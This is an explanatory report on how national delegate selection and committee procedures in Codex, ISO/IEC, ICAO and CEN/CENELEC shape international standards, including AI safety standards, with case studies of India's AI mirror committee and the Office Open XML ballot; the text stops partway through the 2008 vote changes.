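# How national delegate selection shapes international AI safety standards

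## What do national delegates do in the making of an international standard?

An international standard is a published technical document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, for example how to control salmonella in chicken meat, mark a runway or treat bias in an AI system. Most standards are voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. Committees write them, and the members of the best-known international committees are countries, not companies or individual scientists. A country sends a delegation to speak and vote for it at meetings, and puts forward experts who help draft the text. Each country chooses these people by its own methods, so the make-up of an international committee depends on many separate national decisions.

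Committees have worked this way for decades in food, aviation and general industry. The committees that write AI standards are newer, and they adopted the rules of general industry largely unchanged.

### The institutions

The Codex Alimentarius is the main international collection of food standards. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), founded the Codex Alimentarius Commission in 1963 to write it. According to FAO's *Food safety and quality*, its purpose is to protect consumers' health and promote fair practices in the food trade. The Commission's *Members* lists 188 countries and the European Union. Each member has one vote, except that the EU, on subjects where it acts for its member states, casts as many votes as it has member states present. The Commission also counts 246 observers, including trade associations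 and consumer groups, which may speak but not vote. Specialist committees draft the standards. Under the Commission's rules of procedure, one member country hosts and pays for each committee, and every government pays for its own delegates' travel. One recent result, reported by Whitworth (2026) in *Codex adopts standards on chicken meat and allergen labeling*, is a set of guidelines on Campylobacter and Salmonella in chicken meat.

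The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil flight, is based on a 1944 treaty, the Chicago Convention. Its 193 member states elect a Council of 36 states, which adopts standards as annexes to the Convention. States and some international organisations nominate specialists to the panels that draft the standards. A commission of technical experts reviews the drafts, and all member states may comment before the Council votes.

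The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most of industry, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Their members are national bodies, one per country, some private and some public. In ISO, for example, BSI represents the United Kingdom and ANSI represents the United States. Neither ISO nor IEC is an intergovernmental body. Experts nominated by the national bodies draft the standards, and the national bodies vote on them. ISO and IEC run their work on information technology through a joint committee, JTC 1. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Strategic Business Plan* (2025) reports more than 4,500 experts and more than 500 standards in development.

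SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, first met in Beijing in April 2018. ISO lists ANSI as its secretariat, which runs the subcommittee's business. The *SC 42 Strategic Business Plan* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) reports that 75 national bodies take part. Of these, 49 are P-members, which must vote, and 26 are O-members, which follow the work and may comment. More than 800 experts contribute. Each country has one vote in a joint committee, even if different organisations represent it in ISO and IEC.

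CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC. Their members are the national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees of 34 European countries, some of them outside the EU. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, started in 2021, and its main task is to write the standards that the European Commission requested to support the EU's AI Act. Experts from the national bodies draft in working groups. The national bodies vote, and larger countries' votes count for more in ballots on a European standard. JTC 21 also shares projects with SC 42, whose plan includes a joint ballot on a series of specifications about functional safety and AI.

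### One draft's path through ISO

Suppose a national body wants an international standard on how companies should report accidents involving AI systems. It must follow the procedure in the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*, the rulebook that ISO and IEC share (ISO/IEC, 2026). A new edition took effect on 5 October 2026, replacing a common text and separate supplements for ISO, IEC and JTC 1 with a single set of rules (ISO, 2026).

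A national body proposes a project by submitting a form that justifies it, names a project leader and attaches a first draft or at least an outline. Some other bodies may also propose projects, including international organisations with the closest form of liaison. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that works on economic policy, proposed one that is now in SC 42's programme. The P-members then vote by correspondence, normally within 12 weeks. Approval requires a two-thirds majority of those voting, and several of the countries in favour must also promise experts for the work. At this stage everyone represents a country, and a mirror committee, the national committee that follows the international one, usually settles that country's position.

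The project now goes to a working group, where most of the standard's wording takes shape. P-members appoint experts to the group individually, and these experts "act in a personal capacity", in the words of the Directives, and not as official representatives of whoever appointed them. An engineer nominated by BSI is therefore free to argue for a clause that BSI's own mirror committee dislikes. The Directives recommend, but do not require, that experts stay in close contact with the national body that appointed them. The group is led by a convenor, who must put aside any national position, as must the project leader. It develops the outline into a working draft and continues until the experts reach consensus on it.

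Countries rejoin the process at the committee stage, when the secretariat sends the committee draft to all P-members and O-members for at least eight weeks. National bodies return written comments, and the committee must answer each one. Delegations may also discuss the draft at a committee meeting, where only the head of a delegation, or someone the head has formally designated, can cast the country's vote. Under the Directives, each national body has a duty to settle its technical position early, after taking account of all the interests at home. The Directives describe substantial comments first raised at a meeting as counter-productive, because other delegations then have no chance to consult their own countries.

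Even at the committee stage, the experts keep a good deal of control, since comments normally go back to the working group that wrote the draft. The committee chair may also skip this stage on the advice of a convenor who has confirmed that the experts agree. In that case, national bodies get their first formal say on the text when they vote on a nearly finished draft.

At the enquiry stage, all national bodies in ISO or IEC have 12 weeks to vote on the draft and may attach comments, whether or not they belong to the committee. A vote against the draft counts only if the country gives technical reasons. The working group deals with the comments and advises the chair on what to do next. If the draft needs technical changes, a final draft goes out for a six-week vote, in which countries can only accept, reject or abstain because the technical content can no longer change. Otherwise, the text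 can go straight to publication. A project lapses automatically if it has not reached final approval within 36 months, unless the committee obtains a single extension of up to a year.

Delegates and nominated experts have different roles, but the same person often fills both, drafting as an expert and arguing for a country as a delegate. The exception is the chair, who may not also be a delegate in the same committee.

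The members of Codex committees are governments, and their delegates speak for them throughout, so Codex's formal structure has no layer of independent drafters like ISO's. At ICAO, as at ISO, specialists draft the standards, but the 36 states on the Council vote on them and the other member states can only comment. The Codex Commission meets in public unless it decides otherwise, whereas ISO and IEC exclude journalists and forbid participants to comment publicly on what others said in a meeting.

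### Consensus, and why silence counts as agreement

ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues". Opposition only counts if it comes from an important part of the interests concerned, and the process must try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus does not require unanimity, so a single delegation that keeps objecting does not necessarily prevent it. Under the Directives, sustained opposition is not akin to a veto.

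In ISO and IEC, the committee's leadership, chiefly its chair, decides whether consensus exists. The leaders decide which interests are concerned, whether an objection comes from an important part of them, and whether they can meet it without losing the agreement already reached. They must try in good faith to resolve a sustained objection, but if they fail, they record the objection and carry on. A national body that thinks they have broken the rules can appeal within eight weeks.

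This definition depends on whether anyone objects and does not require every member to say yes. Several procedures work the same way. When a committee's officers expect no controversy, they can circulate a proposal for four weeks, and it is approved if no P-member objects. Minutes are approved if nobody comments on them within four weeks. After a committee draft has been circulated, the secretariat may propose to advance the text, and a discussion at a meeting is required only if at least two P-members object within eight weeks.

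Committees do not require every member's express consent because a committee with 49 voting members will always include some with no expert on the subject at hand, and it would rarely finish anything if all of them had to agree expressly. The rule disadvantages countries that are absent or unprepared. An objection only counts as sustained if someone raises it at a minuted meeting and keeps it up, which a country with nobody in the room cannot do. The effect is milder in formal ballots, where abstentions are not counted and the countries that vote decide the outcome. The Directives encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or agreement at home.

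The Codex Commission must make every effort to reach consensus on a standard. It may vote only if those efforts fail, and a simple majority of the votes cast is then enough to adopt the standard. The ICAO Council adopts a new annex by a two-thirds vote, and the annex takes effect unless a majority of member states register their disapproval, so a state that does nothing has in effect accepted it.

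### Why voluntary standards bind in practice

The delegates' work matters largely because ignoring the resulting standard can have consequences for governments and companies. ISO and IEC standards have no legal force of their own, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts* describes the texts as voluntary and enforceable only through national law. However, many countries write such texts into law. One example in FoodNavigator's *Codex Alimentarius* (2025) is the Codex text on HACCP, a method for finding and controlling hazards in food production. Food businesses use it worldwide, and many national laws include it.

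The stronger pressure comes from trade law. Two World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements, both in force since 1995, give international standards a special status. The agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, names Codex as the reference for food safety. Food rules that conform to Codex standards are presumed lawful. A government may set a stricter level of protection, but it then needs a scientific justification that will stand up if another country complains. The agreement on technical barriers to trade, which covers technical rules on products in general, requires governments to use relevant international standards as a basis for their regulations unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. ISO and IEC say their Directives safeguard the principles that the WTO committee on technical barriers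 to trade uses to judge whether a standard is international. The technical barriers agreement covers goods, so whether it applies to AI sold as an online service is less certain.

A dispute about sardines shows how much these rules can constrain regulators. An EU regulation allowed only one species of fish, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as preserved sardines, while a Codex standard let other species carry the name with a qualifying word. Peru, which exports another species, complained. In 2002 the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, ruled that the EU should have used the Codex standard as the basis for its regulation. It rejected the EU's argument that only standards adopted by consensus should count, so a standard that passes by a narrow vote can carry the same weight in a trade dispute as one that nobody opposed.

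The role of Codex texts under the WTO agreements gives countries a good reason to care about who represents them, and it also makes votes in Codex more contentious. FAO's Legal Counsel advised Codex members that, because of this role, their texts should have wide international support. FAO recorded two options, which were to keep the simple majority but work harder at consensus, or to require a two-thirds majority. The simple majority is still in the rules of procedure.

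ICAO's standards have a firmer basis because they rest on a treaty. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state must either apply a standard or notify ICAO of how its own practice differs, and ICAO then tells the other states. If the difference leaves the state's requirements below the international minimum, other states need not recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences it issues under them.

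In the EU, the European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard is then harmonised, and a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that it counts as complying with the parts of the law the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. The AI Act applies this presumption to high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. A developer may ignore the standard, but must then prove for itself that it meets the law's much more general requirements. Unlike ISO members, members of CEN and CENELEC must also adopt every European standard as a national one and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

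### What counts as an AI safety standard

An AI safety standard is meant to reduce harm from AI systems, for example through risk management, testing, robustness or human oversight. Much of SC 42's output fits this definition, but not all of it. By autumn 2025 the committee had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, including work on the efficiency of model training, which has little to do with safety.

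ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025) gives organisations guidance on assessing and documenting the effects an AI system may have on individuals, groups and society. ISO/IEC 42006 (July 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI work. ISO/IEC TS 12791 (October 2024) describes techniques for treating unwanted bias in machine-learning systems that sort cases into categories or predict numbers. It is a technical specification (TS), which committees can publish while agreement on a full International Standard is still pending.

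These documents mostly cover how an organisation should work, and they leave others to decide how much risk is acceptable. Newer SC 42 projects, including ones on AI incident reporting and the risks of generative AI, deal more directly with how current systems behave. Work on the most advanced systems is further off in the 2025 plan, where the working group on computational approaches lists a "potential AGI related topic" under work five or more years away. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of mental work.

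## How do states choose their delegates?

Codex, ISO, IEC and ICAO all let their members choose whom to send, but the limits on that choice differ. A Codex delegate must represent a government, whereas an expert drafting standards in ISO or IEC needs only to be appointed by a national body. Governments usually pay for Codex delegates to travel, while employers usually pay for ISO experts.

### Codex: the contact point and the head delegate

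Every Codex member must name an official as its Codex contact point, who handles dealings between the country and the Codex secretariat in Rome. Countries put this official in different parts of government. Canada chose its health department, Brazil its foreign ministry and Barbados its national standards institution, according to FAO's training manual from the mid-2000s, *Enhancing participation in Codex activities*. FAO cares less about where the official sits than about resources. It suggests that at least one professional with a background in food or veterinary science spend a quarter of their working time on the role, with about as much clerical help.

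Codex sends invitations to the contact points and does not usually invite anyone by name. According to Codex Alimentarius' *Information for delegates*, delegates should register through their contact point at least 30 days before a meeting. Anyone who wants to attend for a country therefore has to go through this one official.

Many countries also run a national Codex committee, though Codex does not require one. It typically brings ministries together with food companies, consumer groups and universities, and helps settle the country's position on each draft. Some of these committees also choose the delegates. When FAO wrote the manual, Brazil's committee had 14 members and met about ten times a year. A month before each Codex session, it approved the national position, the head of the delegation and the other delegates. In Malaysia, the Ministry of Health, as the committee's secretariat,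 decided which Codex meetings to attend and picked the delegations after consulting the technical subcommittees. A national fund paid for government agencies to attend.

FAO suggests that the contact point first ask senior managers in the relevant departments to nominate candidates for head delegate. The managers consider each candidate's post, knowledge of the committee's subject and past work on Codex. The government then endorses a nominee, although in some countries the contact point or the national committee has the authority to do so. The government can also confirm the appointment, duties and funding in writing. FAO presents this as guidance, since a procedure that works in one country may not work in another.

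FAO is stricter about who qualifies. The official delegate must be a government official or someone the government has contracted to speak for it. Head delegates present their government's position, but in practice they also help decide it, because the technical specialist who writes the first draft usually leads the delegation. The government still decides the final text.

The head delegate and the contact point then select the rest of the delegation together. They look for expertise on the agenda and for people who represent the groups that a standard could affect. Organisations outside government can nominate people if the organisation is already on the contact point's list. FAO advises countries to prefer national organisations with a broad interest in Codex, and to aim for a balance between consumer groups, industry and professional associations. A nominating organisation should be ready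 to disclose, for example, its membership, its charter and how it chose its nominee. FAO does not mention the nominee's own financial interests.

Non-government members should not negotiate for their country without the head delegate's express permission. If they express a different view in informal talks, they must make clear that it is not the government's. The delegation can ask them to withdraw if their activities undermine it. Nobody may represent two countries, or a country and an observer organisation, at the same session.

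Many countries can afford to send only one person, so their delegations have no room for such members. FAO and WHO set up a trust fund to help developing countries attend. A country must apply through its contact point and show that its government bodies coordinate their Codex work.

### New Zealand's written policy

New Zealand allows only government officials to be Codex delegates, under the policy in its Ministry for Primary Industries' *Attendance at Codex sessions* (2024). People from outside government, such as representatives of consumer or industry organisations, can join as advisers. The policy sometimes calls them "observers", which in Codex normally means international organisations with their own seats.

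The head of delegation forms the delegation. Before including outsiders, the head must consider whether the delegation needs their informed views during the session, whether consulting them beforehand would be enough, and how many it would take to represent the various interests fairly. These tests favour small delegations, because an exporter who could have sent written comments has a weak claim to a seat, and giving one interest a seat raises the question of what others should get.

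People applying to be advisers must provide information about themselves and their interests. The head of delegation and the contact point decide whom to accept, and successful applicants sign a statement acknowledging the conditions. Advisers pay their own expenses. They sit with the delegates but cannot vote, and they may address the meeting only if the head of delegation asks them to.

Officials and advisers have the same three duties: to act in good faith, to promote New Zealand's interests at the session, and to avoid damaging international relations in ways that could harm the country. An adviser from a trade association therefore owes a duty to the country as well as any loyalty to the association. If the two conflict, the officials have more influence because they develop the national position. The policy does not provide for publishing what applicants disclose, so the public has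 to trust the ministry's assessment of their interests.

### ISO and IEC: national bodies and their experts

According to ISO's membership manual from about 2014, an organisation must document that it is the one most representative of standardisation in its country to become that country's ISO member. The member can delegate its rights to other organisations but remains responsible to the other ISO members. In a joint committee such as SC 42, a country whose ISO and IEC members are separate bodies sends a single delegation, coordinated by one of them.

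Membership fees cover only a small part of the cost of writing standards. ISO estimates that its Central Secretariat accounts for about one fifth of the total. Organisations that manage projects or lend experts cover the rest by paying for travel and staff time. An expert who formally acts in a personal capacity therefore often works on an employer's time, and a national body that wants more experts has to find employers willing to lend them.

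When a committee sets up a working group, it invites the P-members to appoint experts within six weeks. The committee may cap the number of experts from each country, but the P-members choose them. According to the ISO/IEC Directives, only experts in ISO's or IEC's electronic register can take part. A convenor may invite a guest to at most two meetings and must notify the guest's national body.

Convenors should also watch for experts who have stopped contributing. If a national body gives no satisfactory answer about an inactive expert, ISO or IEC removes that person, and the national body cannot reappoint them to the same group for a year. A P-member country that misses two committee meetings in a row and has no active experts receives a reminder, and becomes an O-member if it does not respond.

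### India's list of AI experts

Each national body decides how to find its experts. The Bureau of Indian Standards, India's national body, has published enough documents from its AI mirror committee for readers to follow its process in detail.

An organisation that wants to join India's AI standards committee asks it to co-opt the organisation's representative. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Thirty Seventh Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee, LITD 30* (2024) records that the committee considered four such requests on 3 September 2024, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, an IBM subsidiary, a gaming-industry association and a policy centre at IIT Bombay, a leading technical university. All four entered as invitees, who can become members later if they contribute. The committee promoted three earlier invitees to membership but made representatives of Google and KPMG wait for two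 more meetings. It also decided to ask organisations that had missed the last two meetings whether they still wanted to contribute, and to recommend the withdrawal of any that did not reply.

Before that meeting, the bureau had asked its registered experts whether they were still contributing to their SC 42 groups. It recorded the answers in its *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42*. The version for October 2024 has 86 entries, covering 41 people in ten groups. Most entries give an employer and the projects the person intended to work on. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT company, employed six of them, more than any other organisation. Others came from companies such as Infosys, Intel, Samsung and ABB, and from universities and government agencies.

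Next to 33 of the entries, the bureau noted that it had received no further response. It proposed to remove those people from their groups until they replied and started contributing. The notes don't record attendance at SC 42, so some of these experts may have been active there. Even so, the number of registered experts was a poor guide to how many people India could count on. The bureau proposed to remove six of the ten entries in the working group on data for not responding, and eight of the 19 in the group on trustworthiness, whose work includes robustness and human oversight.

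One group works on functional safety, which concerns equipment whose failure could injure people. On the September list, India had only one expert in this group. That expert had not replied, and the bureau noted that it needed to find others. By October, three more people had asked to join.

The rules say that experts act in a personal capacity, but the bureau wrote in one note that an expert registered through Wadhwani AI, an AI institute, needed to leave a group because he was no longer associated with the institute. This implies that his place depended on his affiliation, though he had also not replied to the bureau and might have lost it anyway.

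The committee gave members until 10 September to comment on the list. It left the final version to its secretary, a bureau official, in consultation with its chair, a professor at IIT Bombay. At the next meeting, the committee agreed to the proposed registrations and removals, and decided that further requests to become an expert would need the chair's approval (Bureau of Indian Standards, *Outcome of 38th Meeting of Artificial Intelligence Sectional committee LITD 30*, 2024).

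The September minutes list 14 people in India's planned delegation to SC 42's October 2024 meetings in France, six in person and eight online. Nine worked for companies, including four for TCS, two for Infosys and one each for ABB, Intel and Samsung. Three were academics, and one was the committee's secretary. The head of delegation took part in a personal capacity, and the minutes give no employer for him. The delegation still needed approval from the bureau's management.

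No ministry official was on the list, and in October the Bureau of Indian Standards' AI committee decided to ask the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology to become more involved. By November 2026, the Bureau's *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* listed someone from that ministry as chair. Its 43 entries include academic institutions, ministries, companies and industry associations, but no consumer group.

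### ICAO in outline

At ICAO, states nominate people who are then supposed to act independently. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*, states nominate the 19 members of the body that reviews draft standards before they go to the Council. The Council appoints the members, who must have suitable qualifications and experience in aeronautics. *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, published by IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, adds that members do not represent the states that nominated them. The drafting panels work under ICAO's *Directives for Panels of the Air Navigation Commission* (2024), which also help states and international organisations judge whether they can nominate members. Article 63 of the Chicago Convention requires each state to pay the expenses of its own nominees on ICAO's commissions and committees, including a separate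 committee for environmental standards.

### Four ways in for company staff

Company employees can take part as members of a mirror committee, as advisers in a delegation, on secondment to a ministry, or as observers for a trade association. The routes differ in how easily an outsider can later find out who employed the person.

States choose their delegates to ISO and IEC mainly through national mirror committees. The US mirror committee for SC 42 belongs to INCITS, a standards organisation for information technology. INCITS's undated page *AI* lists a vice chair from Google, a secretary from Accenture and an international representative from Microsoft. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists IBM, Intel, Nvidia and Lockheed Martin among the participating organisations.

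National bodies differ in how much they disclose about their committees. The Bureau of Indian Standards publishes its committee members' names and attendance. INCITS names officers and participating organisations but restricts access to the committee's annual report. Even the Indian records have gaps, because they list some people only "in personal capacity". People listed this way may still have an employer. The 2026 membership list includes two members twice, once in a personal capacity and once under an employer (Infosys for one, IIT Madras for the other).

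In Codex, company or trade association staff can join a delegation as advisers. FAO gives the example of Peru, an asparagus exporter that proposed changes to a draft standard for fresh asparagus. Peru's official representative at the committee came from the government's export promotion agency, and two exporters' associations each sent someone to provide technical support. Peru later won support at the Commission for changes that helped its industry. Advisers are fairly easy to identify because Codex publishes lists of participants that usually give each person's organisation, but the lists do not show who paid for the trip or what advice the person gave.

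Secondment is much harder to detect. A company can lend an employee to a ministry, which could then send that person to a meeting as one of its own. FAO's definition allows this, since it accepts anyone under contract to represent the government's views. Neither FAO's manual nor New Zealand's policy discusses secondees, so neither shows how often governments do this. A secondee would probably appear in the list of participants under the ministry's name, and an outsider could easily mistake them for a career official unless the ministry publishes its secondments.

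Trade associations can give their members a way to take part in standard-setting without being chosen as state delegates. For example, CANSO, whose members provide air traffic services, encouraged them in a brochure to take part in ICAO's panels, working groups and task forces on behalf of the wider membership (CANSO, 2020). The Air Navigation Commission also invites eight industry representatives to its meetings, according to IFATCA.

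In ISO and IEC, non-profit international associations can apply for a formal liaison, which requires the approval of two thirds of the P-members voting. A category A liaison covers a whole committee. The association's experts can lead projects and, like experts from national bodies, act in a personal capacity. The association cannot vote, but committees should treat its comments in the same way as those from national bodies. A category C liaison covers a single working group, where the association's representatives speak officially for it and cannot lead projects. The association's name is usually public, but the name of the company that employs its representative may not be.

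The table compares the rules and practices of the three systems.

| | Codex | ISO and IEC | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who nominates? | Government departments; outside organisations can propose advisers | P-members appoint experts, often from their mirror committees; liaison organisations can also appoint them | States; international organisations also nominate panel members |
| Who approves? | The government, sometimes through the contact point or national committee | The national body, by its own procedure | The Council appoints members of the Air Navigation Commission |
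| Who pays? | The government or, for some developing countries, a trust fund; New Zealand's advisers pay for themselves | Mostly the employers or other organisations that lend experts | States, for their own nominees |
| Whose views does the person present? | The government's | Their own when drafting; the country's as a delegate | Their own, in the case of the Air Navigation Commission |
| What can the public see? | Lists of participants, usually with their organisations | Depends on the national body: names and employers in India, mostly organisations in the United States | Little, because many committees are closed |

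## How can the choice of delegates change what a standard says?

The people a country sends can affect a standard by drafting it, steering discussion in meetings, or deciding how their country votes. Their influence on drafting leaves little public record because working groups meet in private. Votes are easier to study for anyone who has the ballot results.

### Whose text comes first

The proposer of a project supplies the first draft or outline, so experts from other countries respond to a text that already has a scope, structure and definitions. They can change any of it, but they have to notice the problem, propose other wording and persuade the group. Clauses that nobody challenges stay as the proposer wrote them.

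Suppose the outline for a standard on AI accidents covers only accidents that injure people. Requiring companies to report near misses too would widen the scope, so an expert who wants this needs a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting, the same majority the proposer needed to start the project.

The advantage is greater when the first draft is a finished document. The ISO/IEC Directives allow a committee to adopt a text that another organisation has already published. The committee's secretariat, a P-member or an association with a category A liaison can propose this, and if two-thirds of the P-members voting agree, the text can go to the enquiry ballot without passing through a working group. If the ballot succeeds and the comments do not call for immediate changes, ISO or IEC publishes the text as it stands and keeps the comments for a later revision. National delegates can accept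 or reject the text, but they have little chance to edit it.

### How many voices make a consensus

Experts in a working group speak as individuals, so a country or company with six experts in the room can have six people speak for a proposal, unless the committee has capped the number of experts from each country.

The definition of consensus refers to interests rather than the number of people, so a careful convenor should treat six experts from one company as one interest. This is difficult, because the convenor has to know who employs them and be willing to give less weight to what some of them say. In JTC 21, Europe's AI committee, some experts do work for the same company.

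Having many supporters can also help a proposal win over people who have no firm view. Standards Norway, the Norwegian national body, draws on the psychologist Robert Cialdini to teach delegates that people are more likely to want something if their peers have it. If Germany backs a proposal, for example, other countries may be more willing to follow. This is negotiating advice and the effect isn't measured, but it gives delegates a reason to find allies before a meeting.

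Delegation size stops mattering directly once countries vote, because each P-member has one vote and cannot cast another's. Codex publishes lists of its participants, so it is a better place than ISO to test whether larger delegations do better.

### Who can attend every meeting

A national body's comments can be rejected, and a body that sends comments but no expert has nobody at the meeting to explain them or agree to a compromise.

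Attendance depends on language as well as on an employer's money and time. English is the default for meetings, and working group members arrange any interpretation among themselves. Under the Directives, organisers should allow remote participation where possible, which cuts travel costs but not the hours of work.

These differences make up much of the capacity gap between states, meaning the difference in the money, staff and expertise they can give to committee work. The gap probably grows during a project, because a delegate who has attended for three years knows which compromise produced each clause, and newcomers have to rely on that delegate's account.

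### How a committee's majority becomes a country's vote

A national vote does not show whether the mirror committee was divided. In 2008 the US mirror committee voted on Office Open XML, a Microsoft document format. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards institute, was a member of the committee and reported 11 votes in favour, four against, one abstention and one vote not cast (NIST, 2008). The United States cast a single yes, so the four votes against had no effect on the international count.

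In a committee that splits eight to seven, one new member can decide the country's vote. How easily this happens depends on national rules. AAMI, which runs US mirror committees for medical technology, requires a majority of all members for some decisions and two-thirds of those voting for others. A two-thirds rule makes it harder for a group of newcomers to pass a proposal, but it lets a smaller group block one.

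In *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli argue that these domestic arrangements largely determine which countries get their way. In their account, a country's influence depends on how well its domestic institutions fit the international system, not on its economic power. Those institutions need to tell companies about an international project while its text is still open, and give them a way to settle their disagreements at home so that the country presents a single position.

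*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (Büthe and Mattli, 2011) found that US institutions had the right characteristics in finance but not in product standards, while the reverse was true of European institutions. US interests tended to prevail in private financial rules and European interests in product standards. The US economy was the same size in both cases, so size alone cannot explain the difference.

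Their evidence includes business surveys covering several countries and industries, reported in *The New Global Rulers*. Surveys can show which companies believe they succeeded, but they are weaker evidence of whose wording ended up in a standard. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that European countries each have a vote in ISO and IEC, while the United States has one, so Europeans who agree with each other start with more votes. If Büthe and Mattli are right, the choice of an individual delegate matters less than the national system that settles the position in advance and briefs the delegate.

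### The arithmetic of a ballot

Under the 2026 Directives, an enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, are negative. The same thresholds apply to a final draft. Abstentions do not count in either case.

Suppose 30 P-members vote, along with six other countries that all vote yes. The table shows how the result changes when a few countries change their positions.

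| P-member votes | P-members in favour (at least 66.7%) | All votes against (at most 25%) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 yes, 11 no | 63.3% | 30.6% (11 of 36) | Fails both tests |
| 20 yes, 10 no | 66.7% | 27.8% (10 of 36) | Fails on total negative votes |
| 21 yes, 9 no | 70.0% | 25.0% (9 of 36) | Passes |
| 19 yes, 9 no, 2 abstain | 67.9% | 26.5% (9 of 34) | Fails on total negative votes |
| 19 yes, 8 no, 3 abstain | 70.4% | 24.2% (8 of 33) | Passes |

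Two mirror committees changing their votes from no to yes is enough to turn a clear failure into a pass. Supporters can also get the draft passed by persuading three opponents to abstain, which may be easier. Without the six outside countries, the draft would fail, because nine negative votes out of 30 is 30%.

The national count can also hide much opposition. Suppose every mirror committee has 15 members, the 21 P-members in favour each decided by eight votes to seven, and the nine against each decided unanimously. The draft would pass with support from only 168 of the 450 committee members.

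A country that wants to change a draft can do more with a well-argued no vote than with a yes vote and comments. Under the Directives, a yes vote cannot be conditional on changes to the text, and committees are instructed to make every attempt to resolve negative votes.

### Office Open XML, 2007 and 2008

The best documented dispute over who sits on national committees concerns ISO/IEC 29500, the standard for Office Open XML. Microsoft designed the format for its Office programs and submitted its specification to Ecma International, an industry association. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee that turned it into a standard of about 6,000 pages. According to ISO (2008), Ecma used its category A liaison with JTC 1 to submit the text in December 2006 under a "fast track" procedure, a forerunner of today's adoption process. Countries went directly to a ballot on the finished document.

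A rival format, OpenDocument, was already an international standard, and IBM was among its main supporters. Both camps had money at stake because a format with ISO approval is easier to sell to governments.

Computerworld's *Critics* reported in September 2007 that JTC 1 had 30 P-members when the fast track began and 41 by the vote. The new members were Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Ecuador, Jamaica, Lebanon, Malta, Pakistan, Trinidad and Tobago, Turkey, Uruguay and Venezuela. The secretary of JTC 1 confirmed that all of them could vote. Nine voted yes, Ecuador voted no, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained.

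Andy Updegrove, a Boston lawyer whose firm represented the consortium behind OpenDocument, had predicted that most of the newcomers would vote yes, and he presumed that Microsoft had urged them to upgrade. He conceded in *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007) that their motives had to be inferred from the results.

The other votes weaken that inference. Among countries that were not P-members, 34 also voted yes and 3 voted no, so the newcomers voted much like countries that had not upgraded. Upgrading gave their votes more weight, because they now counted towards the two-thirds test, where the draft was weakest.

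The Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) let any organisation join a working group for a fee. Krantz, writing on his own website, put the fee at 17,000 kronor, or about $2,500. In late August 2007 one working group voted on Office Open XML, with 25 members in favour, six against and three abstaining, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). Many of those in favour had taken no part in the earlier discussions.

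Members of the Swedish group said it had grown from nine to 34 voting members in two weeks. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports their claim that 23 of the new members were Microsoft partners, all of whom voted yes. The figures do not quite add up, since nine and 23 make 32. But if they are right about the 23, the remaining members opposed the format by six votes to two.

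SIS cancelled the result within days. It cited evidence that one participant had voted more than once and said that nothing else had influenced the decision, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). There was no time for a new vote before the international deadline, so Sweden abstained.

Microsoft's standards director, Jason Matusow, wrote in *Open XML*, a company blog post about the Swedish vote, that an employee had emailed two partners asking them to join SIS and mentioned marketing activities and extra support. The employee withdrew the message within hours, and Microsoft told SIS about it. According to BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), another Microsoft manager, Tom Robertson, told Computerworld that someone had also offered money, but implied that none had changed hands. Matusow admitted that Microsoft had encouraged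 partners to join late but pointed out that the rules allowed it. He said IBM had called many of the same companies to ask them to join and vote no, and that Google had also joined late.

The draft would still have failed in 2007 if Sweden had voted yes. Sweden was not one of the 41 P-members, so its vote would have counted only in the test based on all votes, where it would have lowered the share of negative votes from 26.1% to 25.7%.

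The draft failed both tests in the first ballot, which closed on 2 September 2007. Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* quotes ISO's announcement that 53% of P-member votes were in favour and 26% of all votes were negative. The countries also sent in 3,500 comments, which gave Ecma and the national bodies an agenda for changing the text.

Ecma drafted responses, and national delegations met in Geneva from 25 to 29 February 2008 to review them. After removing duplicates, they had just over 1,000 issues to settle in five days. ISO says that the delegations discussed priorities such as accessibility and date formats and voted on the rest. They discussed only about a fifth of the proposed changes. Each country had about six weeks before the meeting to form a view on the rest, which was much harder for a national body with one or two volunteers than for a large one. Microsoft's *Narrative of the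 ISO/IEC DIS-29500 BRM Meeting*, by contrast, cites the broad support for Ecma's responses as a sign that most participants came prepared.

The national bodies then had 30 days to change their votes. Ten P-members moved to yes, seven from no and three from abstention. Kenya and Turkey went from yes to abstention, France from no to abstention, and Venezuela from yes to no. Comparing the 2007 results with the country list in BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) shows these changes. The table's totals for all votes in 2008 come from Microsoft's *Open XML Overwhelmingly Approved as an ISO / IEC standard (IS 29500)*.

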